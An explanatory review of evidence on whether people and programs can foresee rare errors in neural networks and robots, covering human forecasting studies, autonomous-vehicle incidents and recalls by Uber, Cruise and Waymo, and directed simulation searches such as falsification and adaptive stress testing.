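People can guess a network's errors by picking the images that look difficult only if people and networks have trouble with the same images. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared 16 networks trained on ImageNet with people who saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories.

Two observers who are usually right will agree on most images by chance. If each is right 90% of the time, they will both be right on 81% of images and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% even if their errors are unrelated. The researchers therefore measured *error consistency*,

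κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 if the errors overlap only by chance and 1 if both observers fail on exactly the same images.

The table gives κ for pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, like the cat with elephant skin. The last column shows what each value would mean for two observers who are each right 90% of the time.

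| Pair | κ | Share of one's errors that the other also makes |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated observers | 0 | 10% |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.07 | 16% |
| Two people | 0.33 | 40% |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain | 0.71 | 74% |

Someone who predicted ResNet-50's errors on these pictures from what people find hard would do only slightly better than chance. The overlap between networks' errors and people's was also close to what chance would produce for line drawings. It was larger for silhouettes, where more accurate networks made errors more like people's.

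These networks share most of their errors, so another network would be a much better guide to where one will fail than a person's own sense of difficulty. The shared errors also make it less effective to look for mistakes where several systems disagree. D'Amour and colleagues found more disagreement between copies of ResNet-50, partly because they counted any difference among 1,000 labels, while Geirhos and colleagues counted only whether each answer was right. The networks in both studies date from 2020 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

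People can also use what they know about networks. Someone who has read that networks rely on texture might correctly predict that a network will label the cat "elephant". Researchers have to ask people for forecasts to measure this kind of knowledge.

### Forecasting one answer at a time

Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, asked 88 people to predict the successes and failures of a network that answers questions about photographs, such as "What color is the umbrella?" The participants had never seen the network answer a question. They predicted correctly 59.9% of the time, while always predicting success would have been right 61.5% of the time. When the researchers gave successes and failures equal weight, the participants scored 54.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

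They also underestimated the error rate, expecting the network to fail on about 25% of the questions when it failed on 38%. They were often confident that it could count objects, which networks of that period did badly.

In a second experiment, participants practised on 50 photographs, and some of them saw the network's result after each guess. All participants then made predictions for 50 new photographs without feedback.

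| Task | Best fixed guess | Without feedback in practice | With feedback in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the answer will be right | 58.3% | 62.7% | 75.8% |
| Predict the exact answer | 31.4% | 21.3% | 51.1% |

The participants had learned patterns in the network's answers. For example, it usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed. The comparison involved only 28 people, but the improvement was large.

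Even this skill would be little help in finding rare errors. Suppose people could tell a classifier's successes from its failures with 76% accuracy, and the classifier failed on one image in 10,000. They would flag about 2,400 of every 10,000 images, and at most one of those would be a real error. The participants did well partly because the network failed so often.

### Paying people to search

People do better when they can choose the inputs themselves. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) described a game in which players looked for web pages that a classifier would get wrong. One classifier detected hate speech, which appears on fewer than one page in a thousand. If such a classifier is right 95% of the time, checkers have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page it missed.

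The researchers paid players up to 50 cents for each error, and paid the most for errors the classifier made with the most confidence. A hate-speech classifier misclassified 27% of the pages that players submitted, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly across its confidence levels. For an adult-content classifier, the figures were 25% and 16%. The classifier had been 100% confident in about a quarter of the errors that players found. Many of the errors also seemed to belong to coherent groups of pages that the classifier missed entirely.

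However, the players didn't have to foresee these errors, because they saw how the classifier labeled a page as soon as they entered it. They could try many pages and submit only the promising ones. In an earlier version of the game, players had to wait between a few minutes and a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded, which Attenberg and colleagues found worked less well. Unlike testing a web page, which takes seconds and harms nobody, testing an idea on a real robot can take much longer and damage something.

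### Guessing the label of an adversarial image

The best evidence that people can anticipate a network's errors comes from Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019). They showed people images that had fooled networks, including patterns like television static, altered digits and photographs of three-dimensional objects. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), participants guessed which label from a set a computer had given each image, and their guesses were well above chance for most of the images. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition reliably predicts how machines will classify even these images.

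In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed earlier data and ran five new experiments. They found much weaker agreement between people and networks than had been reported, and it varied with the choice of images and the design of the task. For some well-known ways of making adversarial images, people and networks did not agree at all.

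Even strong agreement between people's labels and a network's would not mean that people could foresee its errors, because choosing a label afterwards is much easier. A random guess between two labels is right half the time, but a random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 categories is right once in a thousand. A slight resemblance can also be enough for people to pick the network's label, since a striped pattern may look little like a zebra but still more like a zebra than like a teapot.

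The researchers had also already found the images that would fool a network, so the participants did not have to look for them. An engineer has to find the few such images among a huge number that the network classifies correctly, and they may look completely ordinary. For example, the altered photograph of a sloth that a network labelled "race car" still looks like a sloth.

### Generalising from a few answers

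People usually judge a system after seeing it do only a few things. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this with language models answering written questions, so the results may not carry over to robots.

Participants made 18,972 judgements. For each, they estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. In one example, people who saw a model work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. A person who succeeds at a harder task can usually do an easier one, but this is less true of language models.

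The researchers then trained a program on these judgements to estimate what people would expect from eight language models. They scored each model by how well its answers matched those expectations. GPT-4 scored best (0.569) for a user who relies on a model when its answer seems more than 50% likely to be right, but worst (0.379) for a cautious user who requires 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

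The evidence that GPT-4 was worse than smaller models is weak, because all eight scores at the 99% setting were between 0.379 and 0.392. That setting weights wrong answers so heavily that each score is roughly one minus the average chance of success people gave to questions the model got wrong. So for every model, people seem to have given those questions about a 60% chance of success. There is stronger evidence that people could not tell which answers would be wrong.

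People can learn more over many interactions. Bansal and colleagues, in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describe a user's *mental model* as a rule for deciding which inputs to trust the system with. They argue that a good mental model improves the results people and machines get together, and that developers should keep updates compatible with that model.

A more accurate network can make a robot and its operator less safe as a team. In an invented example, a delivery robot fails at glass doors, which make up 10% of the doors on its route. Its operator has learned this and always takes over at glass doors, so the team makes no errors. An update fixes this problem but makes the robot fail at dark doorways, which make up 5% of the doors. The operator still takes over at glass doors but trusts the robot at dark doorways. The network's error rate falls from 10%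 to 5%, but the team's rises from zero to 5%.

Some of what people learn about a network may still apply after it is updated. In informal tests, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that people who had learned to predict one network could also predict another. Knowledge of tendencies that many networks share, such as relying on texture, is most likely to remain useful.

### Do explanations help?

Explanation tools could in principle save people from learning a network's weaknesses by trial and error. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried three tools alongside the feedback: a chart of the network's confidence in its top five answers, and two kinds of heat map showing which parts of the photograph had influenced the network. None produced a statistically significant improvement over feedback alone, and some participants did slightly worse. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found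 it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

Newer evidence is more favourable. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that explanations helped people detect a biased network and learn an unfamiliar strategy from a network, but did not help in a third scenario. One likely reason is that heat maps show which part of an image a network uses but not what it is responding to there. In the example of the volunteers in orange shirts, a heat map would highlight the person's chest whether the network had learned to recognise bodies or shirts.

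This suggests that explanations are more useful for finding a general fault than for predicting a single error. An engineer who sees heat maps highlight the background in hundreds of photographs has good reason to suspect that the network is relying on the background instead of the object. To predict the next error, the engineer would also need to know when the background will be misleading.

### Can another program predict failures better?

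Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained a second network to predict the first one's failures. It was right 81% of the time using the first network's output scores, compared with about 76% for people who had received feedback. A version that received only the photograph and the question was right 65% of the time. Both versions had learned from about 81,000 examples, while the people had seen 50, so the researchers drew no conclusion about whether people or programs are better at predicting failures.

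The comparison is harder with robots, because the same robot can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 101 people various kinds of information about robot arms doing kitchen tasks. The participants rated their confidence that the robot would succeed, then watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The chance of seeing a success matched the robot's real success rate.

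Only an estimated success rate for the task itself significantly improved people's predictions, and those who saw it were right 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded about 66% of the time on average, so always predicting success would probably have worked at least as well. This comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because Sheidlower and colleagues inferred predictions from confidence ratings and counted "neutral" as predicting failure. Still, if a robot completes a task half the time, someone who knows only that rate can't expect to predict its next attempt with better than 50% accuracy. Most participants also found descriptions of likely failures useful, but these did not significantly improve their predictions.

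Programs have done better at predicting which kinds of situation cause trouble. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied a robot arm that had learned to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the arm's success rate from about 65% to about 10%. An engineer might have expected the arm to cope, because the demonstrations had included objects in many different positions on the table. Having a person stand close to the table made almost no difference.

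The researchers' program predicted that the table would matter far more than the person, without any trials in the new conditions. It worked in four steps:

1. An image generator edited ordinary camera images to show a new condition, such as blue lighting or a different table height.
2. The program measured how far each edited image was from the training images, using the robot network's own internal representation.
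3. It counted an image as unfamiliar if the distance exceeded a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that about 35% of ordinary images exceeded it, matching the arm's normal failure rate.
4. It took the share of unfamiliar images as the predicted failure rate. If 90% of the edited images were unfamiliar, the predicted success rate was 10%.

The team checked the predictions for two robot controllers in more than 500 real trials under 12 conditions. The predicted success rates differed from the measured ones by an average of 10 percentage points for one controller and 19 for the other. The program also ranked the conditions fairly well, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. About an hour of extra demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions made the arm two to seven times as successful there.

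Majumdar and colleagues did not ask people to forecast the same 12 conditions, so the experiment does not show that the program predicts better than experienced engineers. People chose the conditions, and the program could not have forecast the effect of one they left out. It would also miss changes that a camera cannot see, such as a heavier object that looks the same.

An unfamiliar image does not always lead to failure either. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested scores that measure how unfamiliar a scene is to a robot's network. Changes that raised the scores more also tended to reduce success more, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.79. But mild image noise raised some scores without any observed drop in success.

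Other researchers predict performance by simulating what the robot will do:

- *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses a network that generates video of a robot at work. It ranked kinds of condition correctly by difficulty, but its predicted success rates were too low.
- *Colosseum V2* (2026) compares an ordinary simulation with real robots on five tasks. The simulation reproduced the general effect of each change but not the exact success rates.
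- *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) also generates video, from the first camera image and the robot's sequence of actions. Its predicted success rates for six robot controllers, each tested in 90 sessions, had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones.

The correlation of 0.983 is high, but it concerns overall success rates and is based on only six controllers. A method could rank all six correctly and still be wrong about many individual sessions. Programs that monitor the robot during a task can predict individual failures better, but only once the robot is already moving. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports catching 91% of failures this way.

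### Why errors look obvious afterwards

An explanation that seems obvious afterwards may have been no help in predicting the outcome. The failure with the table is easy to explain in hindsight. The overhead camera doesn't move, so changing the table's height changes how every object appears in its images, and the demonstrations had varied the objects' positions only across the table's surface. But success at the new height would have been just as easy to explain, because the arm had practised with so many different positions.

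Engineers also have fewer possibilities to consider after a failure. Before Koopman's team found that a perception system had trouble with yellow clothing, an engineer would have had to pick yellow from a long list of colours, garments, postures and kinds of weather. Afterwards, the engineer had only to explain the trouble with yellow, and the lack of construction workers in the training data was an obvious possible cause.

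In another experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, participants practised on groups of 4 to 16 photographs for which the network had given the same answer. Seeing the photographs together helped during practice, when participants guessed the network's answer correctly 68.7% of the time, compared with 49.3% for people who practised on single photographs. But when everyone moved on to new single photographs, those who had practised on groups were right 41.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the others. The experiment was small, but it suggests that engineers who review a collection of similar failures may understand the pattern and still not recognise the next case.

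## What have rare errors done in working robots, and have the repairs held?

Engineers often learn about a robot's rare errors only from an accident or a near miss. Investigators can then work out which part of the software failed, and the robot's later record gives some evidence of whether the repair worked. In several of the best-documented cases, the classifier was only partly responsible or played no role. Some faults came back after the developer repaired them.

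### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. Hard braking stops a car from that speed in about three seconds, so there was enough time to stop.

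The software detected her but kept changing its mind about what she was.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Where the software expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No forecast |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
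| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software forecast an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and it treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was walking steadily across the road.

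A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. If each measured position is wrong by about 10 centimetres, a speed estimated from two positions a tenth of a second apart is wrong by about 1.4 metres a second. That is about as fast as a person walks, so the software cannot distinguish someone walking from someone standing still. If it keeps a full second of positions, the same errors make the speed wrong by about 0.14 metres a second.

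The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the software's design did not account for pedestrians crossing a road outside marked crossings. People do this every day, so few drivers would consider it unusual.

The planner detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency response, because false alarms were making the car brake unnecessarily. The wait left only 0.2 seconds to respond. The car's human supervisor had been looking at her phone and braked only after the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's assessment of the risks and its oversight of its drivers. The software's faults were in classification, in the forecasts that depended on it, and in planning.

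Uber changed the software and replayed the recorded sensor data through the new version in simulation. The simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the time of impact in the original crash. The replay was an easy test because the engineers already knew what the software would encounter. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, so there is no long record of how well the changes worked on public roads.

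### Why looking again may not help

Engineers often expect a robot's repeated looks at an object to make up for errors in single frames. If a network misses 1% of pedestrians in each look and the misses are independent, the chance of missing one pedestrian five times in a row is

0.01^5 = 10^−10,

or 1 in 10 billion. But if something about the pedestrian causes the miss, such as an unusual outline, the cause will probably still be there in the next frame. The chance of five misses then stays near 1%, which is 100 million times as high.

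Real errors are probably a mixture. Suppose a network always misses 0.1% of pedestrians because of how they look, and misses the rest independently in 0.9% of frames. Its average miss rate is still about 1%. The chance of five misses in a row is

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009^5 ≈ 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000. Doubling the number of looks makes almost no difference, because nearly all of this chance comes from the pedestrians the network never recognises. A tester who knew only the 1% miss rate could not tell this network from one with fully independent errors.

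In the Tempe crash, the car detected Herzberg throughout, but its software could not interpret the scene. It gave her several different labels, based first on radar and later on lidar, and none was right. A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first.

A robot also has to remember things it can no longer see. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, one recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer directing traffic, but then something briefly hid the officer from view. This sounds more like a failure to keep following an instruction than to recognise a person, though the published account is too short to be sure. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November 2026.

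### One pickup, two collisions

Cars that run the same software can also repeat one another's errors. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, at an angle that put it partly in another lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo explained that its software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup was not facing the way the truck was pulling it. The fault was therefore in prediction, the stage between perception and planning. The second car ran the same software, so it was quite likely to make the same mistake.

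Waymo updated its cars and recalled the software on 444 vehicles in February 2024. "Recall" is a little misleading, because Waymo owns the cars and can usually repair them by sending new software. US law requires a recall notice even if the repair is already complete.

In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 driverless cars because their software had sometimes failed to detect thin barriers such as chains and gates. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reports that these failures led to at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024, none of which caused injuries. Waymo said it had already found the problem and was working on updates when a federal investigation began. It had finished installing the repair in December 2024.

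Both repairs may have held. Off the Kuff's *Another Waymo recall* reproduces a list of the company's first six recalls, and neither the later recalls on that list nor any since concern towed vehicles or chains. This is better evidence for the chain repair than for the repair concerning pickups towed backwards at an angle, because cars in cities must pass chains fairly often and such pickups rarely.

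### A collision that the software misread

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car followed its usual procedure and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

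Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash for Cruise, found that a side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view the whole time, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. The main fault was in perception, since pulling over is reasonable after a minor side impact. The planner was also at fault because it let the car move while her location was unknown.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then recalled 950 cars. It estimated that without the repair, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, Cruise would have had to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without another such collision to show that the repair had lowered this rate. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December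 2024, long before Cruise could have driven that far.

### Accidents that may not involve a classification error

In November 2023, an industrial robot that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets killed a man in his forties at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea. He was checking its sensor when it grabbed him and crushed him against a conveyor belt. Early reports said that the robot had misidentified him as a box, and news outlets around the world repeated this.

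Those reports did not establish that the robot used a neural network. Many machines for moving boxes use a simple sensor that detects whether something is in place but cannot tell a box from a person. If this robot worked like that, it had no classifier to make an error, and the important failure was that it could move while someone was within reach. The case is good evidence that factory robots can kill people, but it should not count as a known classification error.

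A Waymo car's collision with a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 is another doubtful example. The NTSB reports that the car was travelling at 17 mph near a school and braked before it hit the child, who reported minor injuries. The braking suggests that the software had detected the child or some other obstacle. Federal investigators are still examining whether the car should have been driving more slowly or could have reacted sooner.

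### Cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's difficulties with freeway construction zones provide the best public record of a repair that did not last. The early part of the record comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Manufacturers write these reports for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, so the account is Waymo's own. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) covers the later part and gives the counts from the second recall.

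| Dates in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn of closures and respond to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars, and installed new software from 16 June |
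| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | Stopped driving on freeways and recalled 4,488 cars |

Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, nine days after it started installing the new software. The new incidents began just after it finished expanding freeway service to Austin in September.

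The April failures were in perception, because the cars "did not recognize" the closure signs. The report to NHTSA says that in May the software put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone, so the fault may have been in planning, in classification or in both.

The two faults need different repairs. Waymo has not published how its planner weighs such risks, but suppose a simple planner assigns a penalty of 10 to driving into a construction zone and a penalty of 6 to staying near some other hazard. If p is the planner's estimate of the probability that the cones mark a construction zone, the expected penalty for driving between them is 10 × p, so the car will drive in whenever p is below 60%. A better classifier would help by giving a higher p when the cones do mark a construction zone. But if the engineers had set the penalty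 for entering a construction zone at 5, the car would drive in even if p were 100%.

Waymo's June repair addressed both possibilities. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to help cars avoid planned closures and to let remote staff help a car that had entered one.

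A person would usually recognise these places easily. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in a robotaxi that drove through a construction zone in May. He had noticed the construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and he said the car sped up.

### How long before anyone could know that the repair had worked?

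The accounts of the second recall list no incidents between 25 June and the end of September, but three months without an incident was weak evidence of success. The 13 cars in April and May made their errors on only three days, several of them probably at the same closure, so they are closer to three independent events than to thirteen. Three events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May is about one every 13 days.

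By the rule of three, 98 days without an event is compatible with a rate of up to three events per 98 days, which is 39% of the spring rate. Showing a tenfold improvement would have taken more than a year without an incident. The comparison is rough because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and reopened gradually, and because the amount of roadwork varies.

The autumn incidents involved 11 cars in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. Waymo had more cars by autumn and was driving on freeways in more cities, so its risk per mile may have fallen, but the June repair had not solved the problem.

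The software update of 6 November failed even sooner. Waymo meant it to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall report quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), but three days later three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. The recall report describes the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which suggests problems in both perception and planning.

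On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety and said they had kept entering zones where people were working, even after Waymo took corrective action in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem.

Accounts of the events behind the order differ slightly. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, in The Straits Times, quotes a department spokesman as saying that three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, while the recall report describes three cars entering one on 9 November. These may be separate incidents. The department also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on 6 November while they were deliberately slowing traffic. Rivers writes that the car briefly drove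 onto the shoulder. It is unclear whether the software failed to recognise the patrol cars or recognised them and planned badly.

Waymo points out that none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. It reported the problem to regulators, filed both recalls voluntarily, and stopped using freeways in other states without being ordered to. It calls such recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology, and its fleet-wide injury record looks good. But people work in construction zones, and a few dozen incidents without harm are too few to show that the risk of killing someone there is low.

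The repeated failures are also evidence about whether construction zones are one hazard or many. Waymo's cars failed to respond to signs at a ramp in April and to cones beside a lane in May, even though Waymo had made repairs in between. If the autumn closures differed from both, the cars were probably learning to handle particular layouts rather than construction zones in general. The public reports do not describe the autumn closures in enough detail to tell whether they differed.

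### Water that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away.

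The fault was in planning. The software had recognised the hazard, so it would have passed a test of the classifier alone. Slowing down would have been the right response to a shallow puddle. More photographs of floods in the training set would not have helped much if the planner still responded to deep water by slowing down instead of stopping.

Waymo responded on the same day by keeping its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It later recalled 3,791 cars, using this restriction as a temporary repair while it worked on a permanent one. Such a restriction can start at once without retraining a network, but it depends on predicting where the water will be. CBS News reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were still entering flooded streets. Some of those streets may have been slower ones that the restriction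 did not cover.

### School buses and a change to one module

American drivers have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped correctly and then drove off while children could still have been crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains this unusually clearly.

Waymo's software has a feature that prevents cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After this change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved it out of the way. The feature had not caused this problem before the release. The software had recognised the bus, so the fault was in prediction and planning. Engineers who tested the feature and the new prediction method separately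 might have found neither dangerous.

Waymo found the first known case of the fault, from 22 September, by monitoring its own cars. Its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating why cars were passing school buses more often. The company began installing a repair on 5 November, 44 days after the first case, and finished on 17 November. It knows of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions. The December recall covered 3,067 cars.

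The operator could find and repair this fault quickly because it was fairly common. An error that happened once a year across the whole fleet would not have produced a noticeable increase for anyone to investigate.

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the repair. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five came after Waymo had told the district about a fix. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet. Wired reported in March 2026 that the district had tried to help Waymo train its cars to deal with school buses. Extra recordings of buses are useful if a network has trouble recognising them or their signals, but less useful if the car recognises the bus and responds by getting out of its way.

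One later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software could not confidently classify the signals, which was some weakness in classification, but the wrong answer came from a person. The repair of November 2025 could have worked as intended and still not prevented this.

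Human drivers do not set a high standard here, since five other vehicles passed the same bus during the same stop, one of them following the Waymo car. Waymo considered how often people pass school buses illegally when it assessed the risk. It has claimed that the November update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the repair. Waymo answered that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and police do not cite every violation. The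 number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus before and after the repair would be much better evidence.

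## Can a directed search find the failures that random tests miss?

Waymo learned about its trouble with construction zones from cars that were already on public freeways. Developers would rather find such failures in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody, but nearly all random simulations run without a failure. A program that steers simulations toward failures can find them hundreds or thousands of times faster. However, it can explore only the conditions its designers let it vary, and a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety.

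### Scoring how close a run came to failure

*Falsification* is a directed search for an input or a course of events that makes a system break a stated requirement. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, describe the most common method. For a car approaching a pedestrian, it would work like this:

1. A simulator runs the car's software in a scene described by a few numbers, such as the pedestrian's walking speed and the moment she steps out.
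2. A requirement states what the car must do, for example stay at least 1 metre away from her.
3. A score measures how close the run came to breaking the requirement. If the smallest gap was 6 metres, the score is 5. A score below zero is a failure.
4. An optimiser changes the scene to lower the score, and the simulator runs again.

Suppose the score falls from 5 to 3 when the pedestrian steps out half a second later. A random tester would just record two passes, while the optimiser would try making the pedestrian step out even later. Some optimisers fit a statistical model of how the score depends on the scene. Others combine and mutate the scenes with the lowest scores, or grow a tree of partial runs by adding small disturbances along the way.

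The score helps only if it gets worse as the scene approaches a failure. Scores based on distance usually do, but when a network steers correctly on one image and into a guard rail on a slightly darker one, the score may not worsen in between. Testers also cannot set a camera's pixels freely, because the image must still show a possible scene. Elimelech and colleagues therefore change the scene a little at a time and rerun only the part of the simulation that each change affects. On a simulated car avoiding obstacles, their method did better than the alternatives they tried.

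### The likeliest way off a taxiway

A search for any failure may return one that would never happen. *Adaptive stress testing* instead looks for the likeliest sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. A program learns by trial and error which disturbances to apply. Its reward for each disturbance a is log p(a), where p(a) is the likelihood of that disturbance, so less likely disturbances get lower rewards. The program also receives a very large penalty if a run ends without a failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so the sequence with the highest total reward is the likeliest one that makes the system fail.

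*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applied this to a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres a second. A small network steered the aircraft using images from a wing camera, taken once a second and shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. In 400 ordinary runs, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds.

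Even 128 pixels allow too many disturbances to explore by trial and error, so the researchers had the search choose only the size of each disturbance and which way to push the aircraft. A verification program then calculated which pixel changes of that size would turn the rudder most.

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changes of up to 0.02 per pixel never moved the aircraft more than 5 metres from the centreline. At 0.028, about seven levels out of 255, the search found changes that moved it more than 10 metres away, which counted as a failure. At 0.035, pushing the aircraft steadily left was not enough to cause a failure, but the search found a sequence that did, by turning it right first and then sharply left. The researchers also tried 5,000 random disturbances per image at this size and kept the most effective one each time, but the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centreline.

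Engineers could understand the cause of the failure. The aircraft had crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes. The researchers repeated the disturbances from other starting points, and the aircraft reached the edge of the taxiway only when it crossed in a gap.

The likelihoods are less informative because they come from an assumption rather than measurements on taxiways. The published values correspond to independent disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.01. The most likely failure used eleven disturbances of 0.04, or four standard deviations each. Under that assumption, the chance of eleven disturbances in a row at least that large is about 1 in 10^46. A real shadow or skid mark would stay in view for several images, which could make a failure vastly more likely, but it would rarely form the most damaging pattern. Julian and colleagues left a check with a real aircraft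 to future work.

### Using the failures from training

Learned controllers fail often early in training, and testers can use those failures to predict which starting conditions are dangerous. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a second network to make this prediction. The tester draws many possible starting conditions, ranks them with this network, and simulates only the ones ranked most dangerous.

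They tried the method on simulated driving and on a simulated humanoid that failed about once in 110,000 random runs. Random testing needed 198 times as many runs as the method to find a failure in one task, and 3,100 times as many in the other.

In *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) independently tested the idea on a controller that brakes for an obstacle on a road with a patch of different friction. Random testing needed an average of 30,298 runs to find a failure, compared with 24 for the failure predictor and 6 for a method that modelled where earlier failures had clustered. The controller had trained for 15,000 runs, and the same number of random tests would have had a 61% chance of finding no failure.

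But the predictor's quality varied a lot with the training process. Both methods may also keep finding the same kind of failure because they learn from old ones, so ten failures found in 60 runs could all have one cause.

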